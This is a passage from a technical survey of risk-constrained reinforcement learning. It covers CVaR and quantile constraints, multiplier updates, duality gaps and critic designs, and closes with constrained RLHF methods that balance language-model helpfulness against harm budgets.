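The theorem allows step sizes of order ε² for the multiplier λ and, with noisy measurements, ε⁶ for the threshold ν, so the threshold changes most slowly, whereas in Chow and colleagues' method the multiplier does. In both methods the slowest variable corresponds to the outermost optimisation. With exact best replies, Chow and colleagues' order would lead to the dual value of 0.5 in the two-action example, and the reverse order can reach 0.25.

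With noisy measurements, the theorem requires about 1/ε⁸ iterations, or 10⁸ at ε = 0.1 if constants are ignored, and each iteration includes policy training. Errors in that training limit how accurate the result can be. The theorem guarantees only a nearly stationary threshold, one that small changes barely improve, and such a threshold can be a bad one. The algorithm caps λ, and with a cap of 10 in the two-action example, a threshold that starts above 0.95 rises to 1, so the agent always goes fast and exceeds the limit. Chow and colleagues' method has the same problem. Lee and colleagues recommend starting from a reasonable guess for the threshold.

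The cap must also be large enough to rule out infeasible thresholds. In the example, ν = 0 scores better than ν = 1 only if the cap is above 1.5, even though the optimal multiplier is 0.5.

Another assumption is that the best Lagrangian value changes smoothly with ν and λ. Lee and colleagues describe this as not particularly restrictive, but the two-action example violates it, because its dual function has a kink at λ = 0.5 when ν = 0. They remedy this by averaging over small random changes in both variables, which requires training two policies per gradient estimate instead of one.

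### What the experiments test

Lee and colleagues trained the Point robot on four navigation tasks in which each unsafe step has a cost of 1. The constraint applies to the worst 30 per cent of steps, with a limit of 0. The table compares the trained agents with unconstrained PPO, using averages over the last ten evaluation episodes.

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, risk-constrained | Reward, PPO | Reward, risk-constrained |
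|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The agents avoided every violation in these episodes but earned much less reward on the button task. The tests do not show a benefit from constraining risk, because with a limit of 0, constraining the CVaR is equivalent to constraining the average. For a cost that is never negative, both constraints require the cost to be 0 with probability 1. No policy can bring either measure below 0, so Slater's condition and the constraint qualification both fail. Lee and colleagues add that other PPO-based methods do not reach zero violations, but training with the benchmark's usual budget of 25 does not require zero violations.

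Tests with speed limits on four moving robots are more informative, because speed varies continuously and the limits are above zero. The learned threshold settled at the speed that the robot exceeded in the worst 30 per cent of cases, as the theory predicts for VaR. Training took up to 18 million steps. Lee and colleagues used equal step sizes for λ and ν, although the theorem requires a much smaller one for ν, and tuned them extensively on two of the robots.

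### Two claims about duality

Lee and colleagues leave open whether full strong duality holds unconditionally. It does not if "full" means that the minimisation over λ comes outside a joint maximisation over policies and thresholds. The two-action example has a gap of 0.25 even though both Slater's condition and the constraint qualification hold. Because the example has only one step, its per-stage and whole-episode risk are the same. Linear programming shows that the partial relaxation is exact without the qualification for finite problems with an uncapped multiplier, but it does not settle the continuous case.

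They also write that earlier work on whole-episode risk, such as that of Chow and colleagues, shows no meaningful relation between the constrained problem and its Lagrangian relaxation. This claim is too strong, because a local saddle point gives a locally optimal policy, and in the example it gives the best one. Chow and colleagues do not prove that the two problems have equal global values, and the example shows that these values can differ.

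Optimising the threshold in an outer problem removes this duality gap for per-stage risk, and also for whole-episode risk if the policy sees the augmented state. Measuring risk per stage does not remove the gap by itself, so the better duality result comes from the order of optimisation.

### Constraints on spectral risk

Spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels, need more than one threshold. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, use a formula that generalises the one for CVaR. The risk of a cost Z is

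min over g of { E[g(Z)] + k(g) },

where g is an increasing convex function and k(g) is a number that does not depend on Z. For a fixed g, the constraint is again on an expectation. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) uses the same step without constraints, on a state that carries the running return.

Searching over all functions g is impractical, so Kim and colleagues approximate the risk measure by one with M different weights. The function g then consists of straight pieces that meet at M − 1 thresholds. CVaR already has this form, with one threshold, so it needs no approximation. For measures whose weights rise smoothly, the error is at most the largest possible total cost times the largest weight, divided by M. If the largest total cost is 100 and the largest weight is 4, M must be at least 400 for this bound to guarantee an error of at most 1.

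The method, spectral-risk-constrained policy optimization (SRCPO), has two levels:

- The inner level trains a policy for each candidate set of thresholds. It switches between reward and cost as CRPO does, so it does not need to solve a dual problem.
- The outer level keeps a probability for each candidate set. It raises the probability of sets whose policies earn a high reward, after subtracting a penalty for any violation.

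In the two-action example, the best feasible reward is 0.25 at ν = 0 and 0.167 at ν = 0.25. Once both policies have converged, 100 outer updates with a step size of 1 multiply the odds in favour of ν = 0 by about 4,000. The outer level compares all the candidates, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum.

Kim and colleagues prove that both levels converge to an optimum if the augmented states, actions and candidate thresholds are finite and some policy is strictly feasible. They describe this as the first such guarantee for risk-constrained reinforcement learning. The drawback is the number of threshold combinations, which can reach a million with three constraints, two thresholds per constraint and ten values per threshold. In practice, one network takes the thresholds as an input, which the theorem does not cover.

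Kim and colleagues tested SRCPO on four navigation tasks and two legged robots, using five seeds and limits on CVaR at level 0.75. SRCPO earned the highest reward among the methods that met the limits. They suggest that this is probably due to its optimality guarantee. The experiments cannot confirm this, because the policies were neural networks and, to keep the comparison fair, did not take the augmented state as input.

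In a comparison of three risk measures on one navigation task, CVaR left the widest gap between the median and the 99th percentile of cost. The risk levels were chosen to give similar cost rates. CVaR weights all outcomes in the tail equally, while the other two put more weight on the worst ones.

### Tracking a risk level instead of a cost

The running cost can take many values, which makes the augmented state space large. One can instead track the share of outcomes that counts as the tail, which always lies between 0 and 1. This uses a different duality, in which CVaR is the highest average cost that an adversary can produce by reweighting outcomes. For a tail share y, the adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/y.

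The adversary can choose one step at a time. After each transition, it assigns a new tail share to the next state, and the agent picks its action based on the state and that share. A separate 2015 paper led by Chow used this decomposition to compute policies by dynamic programming, and many later methods built on it. In 2023, Hau and others found problems where the dynamic program returns a suboptimal policy. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains why.

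A small example, again an original calculation, shows the error. An episode leads with equal probability to state C, which costs 0.5, or to state B. In B the agent can play safe, at a cost of 1.25, or gamble, at a cost of 2 or 0 with equal probability. The tail is the worst half of outcomes. The adversary assigns a share y to B and 1 − y to C. Playing safe is the better reply when y is below 0.8, and gambling is better when y is above 0.8.

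The adversary's best response to this policy is y = 0.8, so dynamic programming computes a CVaR of 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1. But the true CVaR is 1.25 whether the agent plays safe, gambles or randomises between the two. A designer who set a limit of 1.2 would therefore accept this policy, although no policy can meet that limit.

The calculation lets the agent change its action whenever the adversary changes y, which a real agent cannot do. If the agent plays safe, the worst reweighting is y = 1, but at y = 1 the policy would gamble. If it gambles, the worst is y = 0.5, where the policy would play safe. So no value of y is consistent with both the agent's action and the true worst case. Godbout and Durand trace the errors to this kind of inconsistency and prove that the computed value can understate the risk but not overstate it.

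Their analysis covers deterministic policies over a finite horizon. They give an example in which no single deterministic policy is optimal for every initial tail share. They therefore recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest, as methods that track the running cost already do.

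## How do neural-network methods estimate and limit tail risk?

Even when the threshold and the order of optimisation are right, the agent has to estimate the current policy's CVaR from a small number of bad episodes to update the multiplier.

### How few episodes inform the tail

Of 1,000 episodes, 50 fall in the worst 5 per cent and 10 in the worst 1 per cent. With the threshold ν at VaR, a CVaR estimate from n episodes has variance

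Var(max(0, Z − ν)) / ((1 − α)² n).

Suppose episode costs follow an exponential distribution with mean 10, so large costs are rare. The table shows what we can measure from 1,000 episodes.

| Quantity | Episodes in the average | True value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 1,000 | 10 | 0.32 |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 2.0 |
| CVaR at 0.99 | 10 | 56 | 4.5 |

Multiplier updates are about 6 times as noisy under a CVaR limit at the 0.95 level as under a limit on the mean, and about 14 times as noisy at the 0.99 level. Estimating CVaR as precisely as the mean would take 39 times as many episodes at 0.95 and 199 times as many at 0.99.

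Training batches are usually much smaller than this. A batch of 20,000 steps contains 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, so at level 0.95 the tail is the single worst episode. In the example, the cost of that episode averages 36, with a standard deviation of 13. At level 0.99 the sample estimate is still the cost of that one episode, but the true CVaR is 56. With a limit of 50, the multiplier would tend to fall even though the policy breaks the constraint. Carrying ν over from batch to batch, as Chow and colleagues do, avoids this bias but not the noise.

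The per-stage limits in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* are easier to estimate because the same batch has 1,000 steps in its worst 5 per cent, although neighbouring steps are often similar. For whole-episode risk, most neural-network methods learn a model of the cost distribution, so the tail estimate also uses data from ordinary episodes, but errors in the model make the constraint less accurate.

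### A Gaussian cost critic

The simplest model is a normal distribution. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), by Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, used one because its CVaR has a simple formula, so the algorithm can compute CVaR quickly for every sample at every update. They accepted the distribution's thin tail because losses in their setting were bounded.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, brought this critic to constrained problems. Their Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) builds on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly. One network learns the mean future cost Q(s, a) and another its variance V(s, a). If the cost of a step depends only on the state and action, the variance obeys the recursion

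V(s, a) = γ² ( E[V(s′, a′)] + Var(Q(s′, a′)) ),

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The estimated CVaR is

Γ(s, a) = Q(s, a) + k √V(s, a),

where k depends only on the level: 0.80 at level 0.5, 1.75 at 0.9, 2.06 at 0.95 and 2.67 at 0.99. The policy trains on the reward value minus λΓ, plus an entropy bonus. The multiplier rises when the average of Γ over states from the replay buffer exceeds the limit, and falls otherwise.

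The earlier example, with costs of 0, 10 and 100 at probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, shows how far off the formula can be even when the mean and variance are exact:

| Level | True CVaR | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 27.6 |
| 0.95 | 46 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 40.5 |

The formula overestimates tail risk at mild risk levels and underestimates it at strict ones, where a designer is most likely to need the formula.

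Averaging over the replay buffer adds another error. Suppose one episode in ten starts in a bad state and costs 0.1 at each of its 1,000 steps, while the others cost nothing. CVaR at 0.9 is then 100. But the future cost from any given state is certain, so V is zero and Γ equals the mean discounted cost. At γ = 0.99, that is 10 in the bad episodes and 0 in the others, or 1 on average. Yang and colleagues convert a limit on the total cost into a discounted one by spreading the cost evenly over the episode, which turns a limit of 15 into 1.5. The average of 1 is below that limit, so the multiplier falls even though the CVaR of 100 is far above the original limit of 15. In a 2022 extension, they justify using buffer states by noting that in long episodes each visited state can serve as a starting state. That argument works for the mean but not for CVaR, because averaging the CVaRs from separate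 states does not give the CVaR of the whole episode.

### What the first test showed

The 2021 experiment used a simulated robot that starts at random and must reach a fixed goal near a fixed hazard. Each step in the hazard costs 1, episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the limit is 15. The baseline, SAC-Lagrangian, applies the limit to the mean. The table averages 300 test episodes from three training seeds. (WCSAC's published labels give the tail share, so its "0.1" is level 0.9 here.)

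| Method | Mean cost | Mean of worst 10% | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, level 0.1 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, level 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, level 0.9 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

Limiting the mean made the tail 2.5 times as bad as it was with no constraint, whereas WCSAC at risk level 0.9 brought the tail within the limit.

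It's less clear that the tail estimate caused the reduction. Both SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC at level 0.9 incurred almost all of their cost in the worst tenth of episodes, so WCSAC lowered the tail cost by about the same factor as the mean. SAC-Lagrangian with a smaller budget on the mean might have lowered the tail as much. When costs are never negative, CVaR is at most the mean divided by 1 − α, so a mean of 1.5 guarantees a CVaR of at most 15 at level 0.9. The study doesn't include a SAC-Lagrangian run with a budget of 1.5.

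The level 0.1 result also suggests that something else differed between the methods. Limiting the worst 90 per cent of outcomes is almost the same as limiting the mean, yet this agent had less than a third of SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost and a higher return. With three seeds, chance could explain part of these differences.

### Quantile critics

A quantile critic does not assume a shape for the distribution. Given a fraction τ, it outputs the cost that the outcome stays at or below with probability τ. In Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, the network takes τ as an input, and training compares its output Z_τ(s, a) with a target built from a second random fraction τ′:

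error = c + γ Z_τ′(s′, a′) − Z_τ(s, a).

The loss weights this error by τ when the output is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high. At τ = 0.95, an output that is too low counts 19 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the output up to the 95th percentile. To estimate CVaR at 0.95, the algorithm averages the outputs for random values of τ between 0.95 and 1. The rest of WCSAC stays the same.

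Yang and colleagues first compared the two critics on a toy problem whose costs have two separate peaks. The quantile version met the limit at every level tested. The Gaussian version met it only at levels up to about 0.3. Above that, it exceeded the limit by more as the level rose.

The Safety Gym experiments used ten seeds and limited the average cost of the worst half of episodes to 25. The baseline, PPO-Lagrangian, applied the same limit to the mean cost of all episodes.

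| Method | Point, goal: mean | Worst half | Return | Car, buttons: mean | Worst half | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24.5 | 30.1 | 17.8 | 26.2 | 35.1 | 0.45 |
| WCSAC, Gaussian | 37.2 | 38.3 | 19.5 | 58.5 | 63.0 | 7.06 |
| WCSAC, quantile | 20.8 | 22.6 | 9.2 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 0.64 |

Only the quantile version met its limit. On the goal task this cost about half of PPO-Lagrangian's return.

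The Gaussian version did worse than a method that does not account for tail risk. Its multiplier quickly settled at a small value while the real cost stayed far over the limit, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the algorithm treated an unsafe policy as safe. The main danger of using a critic to update the multiplier is that nothing in the update corrects a cost estimate that is too low. PPO-Lagrangian avoids this problem because it measures the cost of whole episodes.

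The quantile critic also learned the mean better, so the normal distribution does not explain all of the difference. When the Gaussian critic constrained only the mean, for which the distribution's shape doesn't matter, the mean cost was still 40.4 on the goal task and 65.0 on the button task. The quantile critic kept the mean at 23.4 and 24.0. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the quantile critic's advantage comes from the tail. On these tasks, it also tested only a mild tail, the worst half of outcomes, and not the strict levels at which the Gaussian formula fails most.

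*Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) combines the two designs. It trains quantile critics, then averages their outputs to get the mean cost and averages the squared outputs to get the mean square of the cost.

### CVaR-constrained PPO

On-policy methods such as PPO discard old experience, but they measure the tail using episodes from the policy they are updating. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) add Chow and Ghavamzadeh's update to PPO and call the result CPPO. It has no separate cost, and its constraint requires the average return over the worst 1 − α share of episodes to be at least β. Low returns therefore replace high costs in the penalty and the multiplier update.

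CPPO resets β after each batch, so β is not a fixed safety limit set by the designer. The new value is the average return of the batch's worst episodes, taken over a larger share of episodes than the constraint uses. For example, the average return of the worst 5 per cent of episodes might have to match that of the previous batch's worst 10 per cent. An unchanged policy generally cannot do this, so λ keeps rising until the tail improves.

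Over ten seeds, CPPO had a higher mean return than PPO on all five simulated robots, including 3,515 against 3,372 on Ant and 183 against 122 on Swimmer. CPPO also tended to perform better when the robot's mass changed or its sensors became noisy. But the main results include only mean returns, not the tail that CPPO constrains. Chow and Ghavamzadeh's method, run with a neural network, scored 929 on HalfCheetah against CPPO's 3,681. Unconstrained policy gradient scored 897, so most of that gap is due to PPO.

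### Quantile-constrained policy optimisation

Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limit the probability of exceeding the budget d. They do so through VaR, written q here, with the Lagrangian

R(π) − λ (q(π) − d).

Constraining the cost quantile q allows the same policies as a chance constraint, but it loses the good duality properties of putting a multiplier on the failure probability. In the two-action example at level 0.9 with d = 0.3, q is 0 when p is at most 0.1 and jumps to 1 above that. The best feasible reward is 0.1, while the dual optimum is 0.37, at λ = 0.9. The slope of q is also zero everywhere except at the jump, so it doesn't show a gradient method how to reduce q. Jung and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the cost distribution is smooth.

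A quantile is not an average, so the usual policy gradient does not apply to it. Their method, QCPO, approximates q by the expected total of the ordinary cost plus an extra cost

(w − 1)(c + γ q(s′)),

where w is large for steps after which the episode is especially likely to finish right at the quantile. Training thus concentrates on the steps that decide whether an episode ends just over or just under the limit. The derivation assumes deterministic transitions.

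To compute w, QCPO needs the probability density in the tail. It trains a quantile network and fits a Weibull curve, P(Z > x) ≈ exp(−(x/b)^k), to the few highest quantiles. The fitted k sets how fast the tail decays, whereas a normal distribution fixes this in advance.

The test used three navigation tasks, ten seeds and target failure rates of 10 and 20 per cent, where a failure is an episode whose cost exceeds 15. PPO-Lagrangian kept the mean cost near 15 but failed in about 35 per cent of episodes. QCPO stayed close to both targets on every task. WCSAC with the Gaussian critic limits CVaR, which should be stricter than limiting the failure rate, but it met the targets only on the simplest task, where it earned less reward than QCPO. PPO-Lagrangian had the highest return on every task, as its looser constraint would suggest. Like any chance constraint, QCPO's does not limit how costly the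 failures are.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also compares its own CVaR-constrained method with WCSAC. Neither comparison is neutral, because both come from groups with a rival method.

### Sampling the tail on purpose

Importance sampling also reduces the noise, by making bad outcomes more common during training and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose a gust of wind hits a drone in 1 per cent of episodes and always causes a crash. About 10 of every 1,000 ordinary episodes then end in a crash, and the crash probability estimated from 1,000 episodes has a standard error of 31 per cent of its true value. If the simulator produces the gust in half the episodes instead, each gust episode gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each calm one a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weighted estimate is still correct on average,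 and its standard error falls to 3 per cent of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 99,000 episodes to match that.

The same weights apply to max(0, Z − ν) in the CVaR formula, and so to the multiplier update. The method works this well only because the designer knows what causes the crash and can control it. As the policy improves, its failures may start to have other causes, which the altered simulator may make even rarer. Changing the probabilities at every step is also risky, because the weights multiply. If each step's weight is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, the average squared weight of a 1,000-step episode is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, so a few episodes dominate the estimate.

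Quantile critics can sample more of the tail without running new episodes, by drawing more fractions between 0.95 and 1. This reduces the noise of the average but doesn't correct any error in the network's outputs. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) warns that the errors of direct sampling can grow when the state has many dimensions.

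### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly kept the quantile critic. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) adds CVaR to a value-based method as a regularising term. A simulated robot reached its goal more often and collided less often with this method than with risk-neutral ones.

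*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) trains several critics, each with M quantiles at the levels (m − 0.5)/M. It measures how much the critics disagree at each quantile and forms a confidence bound there before combining the bounds into a CVaR. This accounts for both the randomness of outcomes and the critics' lack of data. The fixed levels limit how far into the tail the critics can estimate, since with 25 quantiles a single number represents the worst 4 per cent of outcomes.

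*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) addresses the weakness exposed by WCSAC's Gaussian version. A quantile critic still guides the policy, but the method updates the multiplier using the CVaR measured over recent episodes, so the multiplier can respond to a violation even when the critic underestimates the risk. The measurement is noisy for the reasons given above. The pseudocode also updates the multiplier at every step, although new information arrives only when an episode ends.

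If a critic's quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, the CVaR computed from them is provably off by at most δ/√(1 − α). At level α = 0.95, an error of 2 in the quantiles can become an error of up to 8.9 in the constraint, and at 0.99 an error of up to 20. CVaR also gives a stronger violation signal than the mean because it is never below the mean, but this does not make the signal more accurate.

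On a four-legged running task with a limit of 25, their agent had an average episode cost of 3.6, compared with 10.6 for WCSAC and 13.7 for SAC-Lagrangian. It also had the highest return of the three. Their main table reports the average cost but not the CVaR. With nonnegative costs, an average of 3.6 could still come with a CVaR as high as 71 at level 0.95, nearly three times the limit.

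## How are multipliers used to train language models?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Adding a harm budget makes this a constrained problem with one decision per episode, where the prompt x is the state and the whole response y is the action. A reward model, a neural network trained on human preferences, gives the response a helpfulness score r(x, y). A cost model gives it a harm score c(x, y), and the average harm score may not exceed a budget d.

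A penalty keeps the trained model π close to its starting point, the reference model π_ref. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the responses that π gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically. With a weight β > 0 on the penalty, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = E[ r(x, y) − λ(c(x, y) − d) ] − β KL(π, π_ref).

### One best policy for each multiplier

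For a fixed λ, let π_λ be the policy

π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp( (r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β ).

Substituting it into the Lagrangian gives

L(π, λ) = D(λ) − β KL(π, π_λ).

The last term is zero only when π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the only policy that maximises L. The entropy bonus described earlier is the special case in which the reference model assigns every response equal probability.

Suppose a model can either comply with a prompt or refuse. As in the two-action example, complying has reward 1 and cost 1, refusing has reward 0 and cost 0, and the budget is 0.3. The reference model complies 80 per cent of the time, and β is 0.5.

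| Multiplier λ | Probability of complying |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.35 |
| 2.12 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.07 |

The jump at λ = 1 is gone, and the optimal multiplier now yields the optimal policy. Strong duality is also easier to prove than in multi-step problems, because the objective is concave in the response probabilities themselves. However, the solution is optimal for reward minus the KL penalty, not for reward alone.

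### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) combined RLHF with a learned multiplier in *Safe RLHF*, which they believed was the first work to do so. They first collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, because a single ranking forces annotators to weigh one against the other. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a full answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful. Annotators marked each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent on a single combined ranking.

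The cost model learns from both kinds of safety label. It learns which of two answers is more harmful from the rankings, and the safe-or-unsafe labels set the zero point, so a positive cost means harmful and a negative cost means safe. A designer needs a meaningful zero to choose a budget.

Dai and colleagues update the multiplier on a logarithmic scale. With Ĉ as a moving average of the measured cost and α as the learning rate,

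λₖ₊₁ = λₖ exp( αλₖ(Ĉ − d) ).

This keeps λ positive without clipping, but λ increases slowly when it is small. At α = 0.04, an excess of 1 raises λ from 1 to 1.041, but only from 0.1 to 0.1004. The policy update is PPO with the reward and cost weights divided by 1 + λ, as in SafePO. The KL penalty for departing from the reference model is not divided, so its weight relative to the reward grows as λ rises.

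The researchers ran the whole procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. In each round, they collected new answers and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and then fine-tuned the language model. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers.

| Round | Budget on average cost | Starting λ | Learning rate of λ | Cost model's accuracy, safe or unsafe |
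|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 95.6% |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 84.5% |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 | 85.9% |

Annotators judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent after the third round. The final model's Elo rating, computed from human pairwise comparisons, was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the standard Elo scale, these differences correspond to winning 89 and 80 per cent of comparisons.

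The multiplier explains only part of the improvement, because each round also added new data and attack prompts. A better test is the comparison with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights reduced either helpfulness or harmlessness, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive multiplier in GPT-4's evaluation. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) reused the same multiplier update for models that also take images as input.

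### Budgets on an over-optimised reward

A reward model only approximates what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the first model's labels and then optimised against it. Optimising too far against such a proxy can lower the true score.

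In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) based a constraint threshold on the "proxy point", beyond which the true score falls as a proxy reward rises. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two proxy rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. The true score was an average of other automatic text-quality measures, and it rose and then fell as each proxy reward increased. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points.

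Their most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to the original while requiring each proxy reward to equal its proxy point. An equality constraint needs a multiplier that can take either sign. The multiplier is positive when the reward is below its proxy point, which encourages a higher score, and can turn negative when the reward is above it, which discourages one. A version that only required each reward to be at least its proxy point let the intent score rise above that point and ended with slightly worse results.

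Both versions beat PPO with fixed weights, even though those weights were tuned over ten runs, the same number used to find the proxy points. Setting the thresholds 10 per cent lower or higher reduced the final score. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that adaptive weights help because even the optimal multipliers, if held fixed, may not lead to the right policy. That argument applies when several policies are tied for optimal under those multipliers. The KL term rules out such ties here, so adaptive weights probably help for another reason.

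The method needs the true score to find the proxy points. A variant saves much of the computation by adjusting the thresholds during a single run with a gradient-free search algorithm, but it still needs the true score and sometimes converged to a local optimum. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the constrained method to a single learned reward model, again using a gold model to find the proxy point.

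### Solving for the multiplier before training

Because π_λ has an explicit formula, the dual function does too:

D(λ) = λd + β E log( E exp( (r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β ) ).

The inner average is over the reference model's responses, and the outer one is over prompts. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use this to find the multiplier without training the language model at all:

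1. Sample responses from the reference model and score them for reward and cost.
2. Minimise D over λ using these scores.
3. Fine-tune the model once on the reward r − λ⋆c.

In the example above, the reference model's 80 per cent compliance rate is enough to compute λ⋆ = 2.12. Huang and colleagues illustrated the second step with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and gradient descent on λ converged quickly. They set the budget as a required improvement over the reference model's average safety score. A designer who changes the required improvement can reuse the same scores to find the new multiplier.

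The estimate depends on which answers the reference model produces. If the model gives a safe answer to some prompt only once in 1,000 attempts, there is an 88 per cent chance that 128 samples will include no safe answer, and the calculation then does not capture how much a higher λ could achieve on that prompt. *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, from 2025, also replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty.

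### Correcting for an imperfect model

Step 3 assumes that fine-tuning reaches π_λ, but a transformer may only come close. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore returns to dual descent, starting from the one-shot multiplier. Each round fine-tunes the model for one pass through the data, measures the new model's safety on 64 responses to each of 600 prompts, and adjusts λ. The fine-tuning uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reinforcement learning loop.

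Their theory measures the imperfection by ν, the counterpart of ε for the ε-universal policies of Paternain and colleagues, except that ν also covers errors in the KL divergence from the reference model. If scores have size at most M, the duality gap is at most

(M + β + Mλ_ν) ν,

where λ_ν is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter constraint. With M = 20, β = 0.1, λ_ν = 1 and ν = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.4.

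The guarantee on the constraint is much weaker, because the error in average safety scales with √ν and grows as β shrinks. With the same numbers and a standard deviation of 10 in the safety scores, the bound for the one-shot policy is at least 28, which is larger than M. Reducing the bound to 1 would require a ν of about 0.00001. Errors also build up over a response, as they do over an episode, so an error of 0.001 per token (a word or part of a word) can become 0.5 over 500 tokens.

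For multipliers of equal size, the theorem's bound on the constraint error is at least twice as large for the iterative method as for the one-shot method, so only the experiments support iterating. In tests with Alpaca-7B and required safety improvements from 3 to 9 points, the iterative method came closer to every target, while the one-shot method tended to fall short of low targets and overshoot high ones. The iterative method also produced more helpful models at a given level of safety.

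In a second test, Zhang and colleagues required a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to achieve minimum gains in both harmlessness and humour. The model generally met both targets. Its helpfulness rose by 1.11 when each target was 0.2 and by 0.78 when each was 0.5, but fell by 0.02 when each was 1.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) proves bounds on reward loss and constraint violation, but leaves open the extension to parametrised policies because the problem may then be non-convex.

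### When safe answers pay for harmful ones

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. They replaced this with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee a limit on every response. But their cost scores can be far below zero, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If nine responses have a cost of −5 and the tenth has a cost of 15, the average is −3, which meets the limit used in the later rounds. If costs can go as low as −20, as many as 85 per cent of responses could be slightly harmful within the same limit.

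Replacing negative costs with zero removes the credit. The nine safe responses then each count as zero, and the average in the first example becomes 1.5. A chance constraint on the share of harmful responses also removes the credit. Under either change, less harm on one prompt can still offset more harm on another.

Adding a second prompt to the earlier example shows this. The two prompts are equally common and have the same rewards and costs, but the reference model complies with the second only 20 per cent of the time. If the average cost is limited to 0.3, the optimal multiplier is 1.63, and the trained model complies harmfully with the first prompt 53 per cent of the time and with the second 7 per cent. Limiting the cost to 0.3 on each prompt requires a multiplier of 2.12 for the first and 0.73 for the second. With millions of possible prompts, a network would have to predict the multipliers,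 which would bring back the instability of state-dependent multipliers.

A high-confidence constraint limits the chance that a model passes a test by luck. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, a 2025 method that replaces the limit on expected cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. For example, to show with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of responses are harmful, a designer needs 299 randomly drawn responses, none of them harmful. If the guarantee covers an average cost, though, safe answers can still offset harmful ones.

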